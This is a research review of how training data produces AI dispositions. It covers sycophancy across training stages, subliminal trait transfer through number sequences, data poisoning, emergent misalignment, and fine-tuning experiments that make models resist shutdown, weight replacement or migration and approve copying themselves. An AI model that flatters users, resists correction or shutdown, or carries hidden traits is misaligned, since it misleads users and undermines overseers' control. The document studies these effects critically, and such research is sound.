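In a late 2026 study of sycophancy, Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. In most lines, the models already yielded to users' opinions before post-training, but they started at different stages. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded at its first public checkpoint. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability that the model would change its verdict when a user stated an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining that added instruction data to the mix. In Apertus 8B, this extra probability stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it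 from 0.10 to 0.27.

Post-training raised or lowered the average amount of yielding by a median of only 0.11, but it changed the item map much more. To measure the change in the item map, Huang and Cai used each checkpoint to predict the released model's map. They report the fraction of the prediction error that the checkpoint's responses to pressure removed, after accounting for its responses without pressure. A value of 0 means that the responses to pressure added nothing, and 1 means a perfect prediction.

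The median for pretrained base models was 0.03. The main exceptions were five OLMo-3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, whose maps the base predicted much better. For the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 models, checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning reached 0.39 to 0.89. Across nine training recipes, most checkpoints after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reached 0.78 to 0.97. Another model trained from the same base predicted much less well. For example, Tülu-3 8B's own DPO checkpoint reached 0.85, while a sibling model reached 0.19.

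An influence study that traces one sycophantic answer examines a single item, and pretraining behavior predicts single items least well. Pretraining data may therefore explain much of why a model yields at all, but little of why it yields on one question and not another.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models for sycophancy at each major stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user disputes it. The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with a user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating a user's feelings or avoiding direct advice.

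| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
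| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, contrary to a common view. OLMo 3's largest late increase, 11.7 points on the Perez test, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked automatically.

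This is consistent with the finding that DPO largely determines the item map, because preference training can change which questions a model yields on without much changing how often it yields overall. The evidence on base models is less consistent. Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave up correct answers, but Huang and Cai cite another 2026 study in which this was largely absent before post-training. That study used simple challenges, while SycEval's rebuttals escalate to justifications and citations, which may explain the difference.

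Steering results also don't always match behavior. In OLMo-3, DPO weakened the effect of the sycophancy vector but raised scores on all three of Yang and colleagues' tests, possibly because a model that is already more sycophantic has less room to become more so when steered. A smaller steering effect is therefore not enough to conclude that training reduced the disposition.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible for sycophancy. They found a direction for it in each final model's activations and measured how strongly samples of training data activated that direction. Supervised fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all for supervised fine-tuning. Preference training may still encourage sycophancy, because the preferred answers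 activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three model families. The team stresses that these scores don't establish what caused the behavior.

Part of a model's sycophancy may originate outside its own training. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other AI models that had already gone through preference training. If the new model picked up sycophancy from their answers, scoring every document in its corpus would identify those answers but not the earlier training that shaped them.

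### When content doesn't show what a model learned

Data from other models can transmit a trait even when the text has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely follow in their own experiments:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example.
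2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model, usually a copy of the same original model, on the remaining sequences without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats much more often than before, although no training example mentions an animal. Someone who read the most influential documents for its answer would see only numbers and have no reason to connect them with cats.

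Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which affects the numbers the teacher writes. Training on those numbers then shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction, which also affects what the student writes about animals. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers, nearly all of the transfer to the student disappeared.

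Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Its strength also depended on the rank of the addition, which limits how complex the change can be. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen student trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A preference that nearly disappears when the system prompt changes is hardly a disposition. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that experiments like these can't show whether a student that often says "cat" has acquired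 the teacher's preference for cats or only the concept.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found fewer limits on subliminal learning. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, the effect persisted when all the weights were trained, even with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective. It also occurred between different models, but much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

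Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Much of the signal can therefore lie in how often numbers occur across the whole dataset, which can't be seen from any single sequence.

Hidden signals can also reach a model without any text from a teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trains only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge model, and can still acquire the judge's hidden trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference data by how well it agrees with a biased teacher.

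These experiments are a counterexample to the general premise, but they don't make it likely that science fiction influences shutdown answers through hidden signals, because human authors are not copies of the model trained on their books and the stories have an obvious connection to the answer. The problem is more serious for post-training data, especially when related models write or score it.

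Influence scores may still work when a trait is passed on through subliminal learning. They depend on gradients, so they could in principle rank a number sequence highly for an answer about cats, even though a reader would dismiss the sequence as noise. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that identified subsets that carry a trait within otherwise harmless datasets, which suggests that such data can be found even when its content looks irrelevant.

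### Many documents from one kind of source

Even if influence is spread over many documents, researchers may still be able to trace and remove the source of a disposition if the documents all belong to one corpus region. Suppose 1,000 stories about AI each raise the log-probability of a refusal by 0.001. Removing one story would barely change the probability of the refusal, but if the effects added up, removing all 1,000 would divide it by about 2.7.

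Such a region can be easier to trace than any of its documents. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.01, an effect of 0.001 is too small to detect in one story. But the average over 1,000 stories has a standard error of about 0.0003, so the effect would be detectable there. This works only if the errors are largely independent. Averaging would not remove an error common to all the stories, such as one caused by leaving out the attention layers.

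It may also be practical to remove stories about AI without ranking documents, since a classifier could filter them out by topic. But the scores alone can't predict the effect of removing them, partly because other texts, such as stories about people who fear death, might teach the same behavior.

A region of training data can be defined by its origin as well as by topic or genre. In subliminal learning, the influential documents were all written by the same model, so developers could find them using records of where the data came from, but not with a topic filter. If a disposition instead comes from fiction and dialogue in general, developers could identify the region easily but might not be able to remove it without making the model worse at many other things.

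### Three explanations of a refusal

An assistant's refusal to be shut down could have at least three explanations. The model may recall a script from texts in which an AI objects to being shut down. It may have learned a general procedure for working out what a particular character would say. Or pretraining may have made both refusal and acceptance possible, and post-training selected refusal. The table shows the influence scores that each explanation predicts for pretraining documents.

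| Sense of concentration | Recall of a script | General procedure | Selection by post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength per document | High for texts with the script, unless there are many copies | Low | Similar for refusal and acceptance |
| Top share | Large if few texts contain the script | Small | Similar for refusal and acceptance |
| Specificity | High, with little overlap between AI characters and others | Low, with the same documents affecting many characters | Low between refusal and acceptance, which share many documents |
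| Volatility | High, because some situations have more scripts than others | Low | Similar for refusal and acceptance |

Specificity is probably the most useful of these for distinguishing a script from a general procedure. Researchers could compare an AI that objects to shutdown with a human character who pleads for their life and a pirate who refuses to give up a ship. The influential training data should overlap mainly among the AI answers if the model relies on a script about AI, and across all three characters if it uses a general procedure. The answers would need similar lengths and formats, because formatting alone can make influence scores correlate.

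The existing results don't clearly favor one explanation. The shutdown query's influence scores had a heavier tail than those of most queries Grosse and colleagues plotted, which fits the idea that the model was following a script. But one of the query's top-ranked documents was about a man close to death in a desert, so any script must be abstract enough to cover humans as well as machines. The team considers imitation the simplest explanation, although influence from a general ability to plan could be spread across too many documents to show at the top of a ranking.

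To test for selection, researchers would also need to score post-training data, where some examples should favor refusal over acceptance. A simpler check is to give the base model and the assistant the same prompts and compare how often they refuse. If the base model already refuses as often when writing as an AI assistant, post-training isn't needed to explain the average rate. Post-training could still explain which prompts lead to a refusal, as it does for sycophancy. The explanations are also compatible, since post-training could make a model more likely to use a script or procedure it learned in pretraining.

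## Experiments that change the training documents and measure the disposition

Researchers can test whether certain documents cause a disposition by training one model with them and another without them, then comparing how the two behave in many situations. This is more direct than scoring the documents, because it measures what training did, including the combined effect of documents that repeat one another. Researchers can also repeat the comparison after post-training.

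Adding documents to the training data can show that they are able to produce a disposition, but not that they are its source in ordinary models. For example, a model may start to argue against shutdown after researchers add 1,000 answers that do so, but an ordinary model that resists shutdown may never have trained on anything like them. Removing documents from an ordinary corpus is a better test of where a disposition comes from. However, a disposition that survives the removal may have had several sources, any one of which would have been enough to produce it.

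### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed only in their text about AI. They trained the unfiltered model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about hostile nonhuman characters such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents.

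The remaining models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. In one set, the AI chooses an aligned action, such as building a successor that follows its developers' goals, and in the other it chooses a misaligned one. Language models wrote about 7.5 million documents for each set, including research papers, news articles and science fiction. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training tokens.

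The team measured the disposition with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an AI one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of these questions from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents cover the situations in them. The other 1,503 questions come from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for them. All the models went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

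The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The "final stage" is an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic.

| Text about AI | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
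| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned AIs added in the final stage | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Aligned AIs added in the final stage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

Only the filtered model tests which part of an ordinary corpus the disposition comes from. The base model trained without text about AI made misaligned choices 14 percentage points less often on the article questions. After post-training, the difference was between 4 and 10 points, depending on the system prompt. Ordinary web text about AI seems to contribute to misaligned choices. But the filtered model still made them in 31% of cases, so other text or error must account for those.

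Some of the difference could also come from the test. Each question had two options and the team averaged over both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option would get 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias toward one position, which would pull its rate toward 50%. The team also did only one run per corpus because of the cost of pretraining.

Guessing is an even bigger concern for the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout training, because its rate of 50.8% is about what random guessing would give. The rates of 67.2% and 73.5%, from adding the documents later in training, are much stronger evidence that the documents made the model prefer misaligned actions.

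After post-training, the model that had seen documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. A document can thus have opposite effects on a base model and on the finished assistant.

Most of the other differences shrank in post-training but did not disappear. The advantage from adding documents about aligned AIs throughout fell from 36 points to 22, and the harm from adding documents about misaligned AIs in the final stage fell from 29 points to 11. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have removed more of the effect.

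Tice and colleagues also tested whether fiction works as well as the synthetic documents. They added either about 880 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI companion, or about 350 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both were much less effective than the documents about high-stakes choices. The team points out that many of the tokens in stories are plot and scenery, and that the synthetic documents closely resemble the test. This is some reason to doubt that stories about AI have a large effect for their length, but the team tested only stories about good characters, not ones in which an AI refuses to be switched off.

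Other training can produce the same low rate of misaligned choices, so the rate alone isn't enough to identify the kind of training behind it. The post-trained OLMo-3 7B, which wasn't trained on these synthetic documents, made misaligned choices on 15.2% of the article questions, the same rate as the model trained on documents about aligned AIs in the final stage.

### Statements about what the model is

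Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, used far fewer documents, none of which described the behavior they measured. They fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to when a model uses it. They trained five versions of each model, each with a different answer: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The weights version, for example, learned that it is a specific set of trained parameters and ends when no copy of that set remains.

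Hao and Ho trained each version on 1,200 dialogues made by rewording 100 questions. They used another model to check that no dialogue contained a preference, intention, action, value judgment or claim about consciousness.

In the main test, each proposal would end one of these five things and leave the others unchanged. One proposal is to replace the model's parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Both sets of parameters meet the team's requirements, and the operator leaves the decision to the model. Hao and Ho collected 64 answers from each model to each proposal.

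They report that the trained versions rejected the operation that would end their own "self" 8 to 52 percentage points more often than the original models did. For the other operations, the rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so training didn't make the models resist change in general.

But the rates they publish for individual models don't match the reported increases. The table averages those rates over the five models.

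| What the operation ends | Original models | Versions trained to identify with it | Versions trained to identify with something else | Reported increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% | 45 |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% | 52 |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% | 27 |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% | 8 |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% | 24 |

The averages imply changes of about +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points from the original models. The reported increases are closer to the gap between versions trained to identify with the thing at stake and versions trained to identify with something else. Some of the averages for the original models are also less reliable. The original gpt-oss reached a decision in only 9 of its 64 answers about its weights, and the 29% for the running process comes mostly from Gemma, whose listed rate is 100%.

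The evidence that the effect is selective is stronger than the evidence for its size. In every row, models protected a thing more often if they had learned to identify with it than if they had learned to identify with something else. For goals and preferences, though, the original models already rejected most changes, and the gap arises because models that learned to identify with something else became more willing to accept them.

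The dialogues also changed answers about copying. Hao and Ho asked the models to approve a full copy of themselves that would bring no benefit to the task. Approval averaged 15% for the original models and between 42% and 53% for the four versions whose "self" could exist in several places. The running-process version, which by definition can't have copies, approved 24%. Gemma's approval, however, fell from 69% to 12% or less in every version.

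The dialogues never describe an ending as bad, so the model's tendency to reject one must come from earlier training. A plausible source is the large amount of text in which people and characters try to stay alive. If so, the model had already learned from that text that a self is something to protect, and the 1,200 dialogues determined what it protected. Scoring only the dialogues would miss the much larger source.

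Hao and Ho trained each version once and did not test whether the effect survives later training. They also had the model choose between stated options in their scenarios, so they measured what it says it would do.

### Answers that argue for staying in operation

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* includes a more explicit attempt to install self-preservation. In this study, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on answers to questions about AI and shutdown. They compared three sets of 1,362 answers to the same 454 prompts:

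- In the one-shot set, GPT-4.1 followed instructions to treat continued operation as valuable and to argue for it when shutdown came up.
- In the rewritten set, GPT-4.1 revised those answers to make the reasons for continuing more explicit and persistent.
- In the stripped set, another model removed the first-person preference from the rewritten answers but kept their recommendations.

When a user asks whether the model wants to keep answering questions, the rewritten answer says that the model does and that it strongly values continuity. The stripped answer says that maintaining this ability is useful, but still warns that ending operation would lose shared history.

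Another AI model held conversations of up to eight turns with each trained model to test whether the behavior spread beyond such questions. The conversations covered 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout or deactivation. A judge model scored the self-preservation in each conversation from 1 to 10. Scores of 5 to 7 mean clear attempts to delay or redirect the change, and scores of 8 to 10 mean persistent, strategic resistance.

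Models trained on the rewritten answers had the highest average score over three training runs. In one scenario that scored 8, the model was acting as a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available itself, citing the troubleshooting context it had built up. It didn't refuse or deceive anyone, and the instructions behind its training answers were to accept that humans have the final say.

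De la Fuente and Conmy caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the stripped answers still contain arguments for continuation. It does suggest that explicitly stating a first-person stake produces a stronger disposition than giving practical arguments for the same recommendation.

The wording of training examples can have effects that their meaning doesn't explain. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on math answers with the final result in a box, then counted boxed answers to questions outside math. The rate was 10.3% after training on the examples alone and 94.5% when each example began by stating the policy. But a sentence that only described the question as one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, which they can't explain. The self-preservation experiment has no comparable control, so some of its effect could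 come from features of the rewritten text other than the argument.

They tested whether a related behavior survives later training, but not whether self-preservation does. Other researchers had trained Qwen3-32B to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to harm people or copy itself elsewhere in test scenarios. After further training on harmless examples, the model lost up to 88% of that improvement. A version that was first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy lost at most 39%. The figures each come from a single run, but they suggest that a disposition installed by fine-tuning alone can be fragile.

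### Narrow examples with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to advocate enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Unlike in the previous experiment, the training answers don't openly express the disposition that the researchers measure.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each one on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For comparison, they trained other copies on good advice in the same field. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, collected 30 answers to each, and had a judge model score the answers for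 alignment and coherence.

After training on harmful advice, between 17% and 35% of answers were coherent but misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. This comparison rules out the subject matter as the cause. The evaluation used only eight questions, so the percentages could change considerably with a different set.

Vetter and colleagues trace emergent misalignment to persona features, which are internal directions for characters such as a villain. They think a model acquires these features during pretraining and that fine-tuning then amplifies them. They used the features to select related documents from a million web pages and fine-tuned models on them. These human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

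A document can therefore be closely related to a disposition without producing it in fine-tuning. The format may matter, because an answer in an assistant's voice trains the model on what the assistant would say, while a web page about a villain doesn't. The web pages could still be a source of the disposition if they help form the persona during pretraining, before the model has an assistant character.

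Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about aligned AIs did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. A large body of text can thus change a model's usual choices, but a later, narrower dataset can still change them again.

### How many documents were enough

| Study | Documents | Share of the data in that stage | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | About 7.5 million | 1% | AIs in high-stakes situations, in many formats |
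| Tice and colleagues, final stage | About 680,000 | 50% | The same |
| Vetter and colleagues | 5,400 | 100% | Harmful advice in one field |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | 1,362 | 100% | Answers about AI and shutdown |
| Hao and Ho | 1,200 | 100% | Answers about what "I" refers to |

The figure of 680,000 assumes that the final-stage documents were average in length. All these numbers are upper limits on how many documents are needed to produce a disposition, because the researchers chose datasets that worked and did not look for the smallest ones that would. Tice and colleagues note that their base models usually reached their final rates early in midtraining, so fewer documents might have had the same effect.

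In every case, text on one subject was enough to change the disposition, but the documents were very repetitive. Hao and Ho's 1,200 dialogues restate a definition only a few sentences long. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents for each situation and each choice. Influence could therefore be concentrated in a single message even when it is spread over many documents.

The number of documents is also hard to interpret without knowing when they appear in training. Adding synthetic documents only in the final stage took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout, and less than 0.1% of all the tokens the base model saw. Yet documents about misaligned AIs raised the base model's rate by 29 points when they appeared in the final stage, compared with 6 points when they appeared throughout. A few thousand fine-tuning examples have the same advantage because they come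 last and make up all the data in their stage.

Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can install a narrow, triggered behavior, even as models and corpora grow. A disposition that appears in many situations without a trigger may require more documents, because ordinary documents about the same situations compete with the added ones.

The small fine-tuning sets are therefore weak evidence that dispositions in ordinary models have few sources. They show that a few thousand documents can redirect a model that has already learned what selves, villains and assistants are like, but learning this may have taken a large part of the corpus. Researchers could test this by repeating Hao and Ho's fine-tuning on the filtered and unfiltered models that Tice and colleagues have released. If the filtered model, after being trained to identify with its weights,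 were much less protective of them than the unfiltered model, the effect of the dialogues would depend substantially on text about AI.

### Removing the documents with the highest scores

None of the experiments above tests whether influence scores identify the sources of a disposition. To test this, researchers would need to score the documents for a behavioral query, remove the highest-scoring ones, retrain the model and measure its behavior across many situations. They would also need to compare this with removing the same number of random documents from the same region of the corpus, to see whether choosing documents by score works better than choosing them by topic alone.

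Coalson and colleagues' experiment on toxic output comes close, but toxic language is easier to recognize than the origins of a preference about shutdown. Matlin and colleagues' unlearning experiments tested abilities rather than dispositions. Tice and colleagues also cite research that uses attribution to link misaligned behavior to particular training examples, including a 2025 workshop paper by Jaburi and colleagues on mitigating emergent misalignment.

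The compute needed for pretraining is a serious obstacle. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Three runs each on the complete corpus, the corpus without the top-scored documents, and the corpus without a random set of documents about AI would take about 180,000 GPU-hours.

A first test could use fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining. Researchers could mix a few thousand examples of harmful advice into a larger set of good advice, score every example by its influence on a range of misaligned answers, and repeat the fine-tuning without the highest-scoring examples. If removing 50 examples eliminated most of the misalignment, the disposition would depend on a small number of documents. If the misalignment declined only in proportion to the number of harmful examples removed, it would depend on many similar ones, and filtering out harmful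 advice might work as well as removing examples by score.
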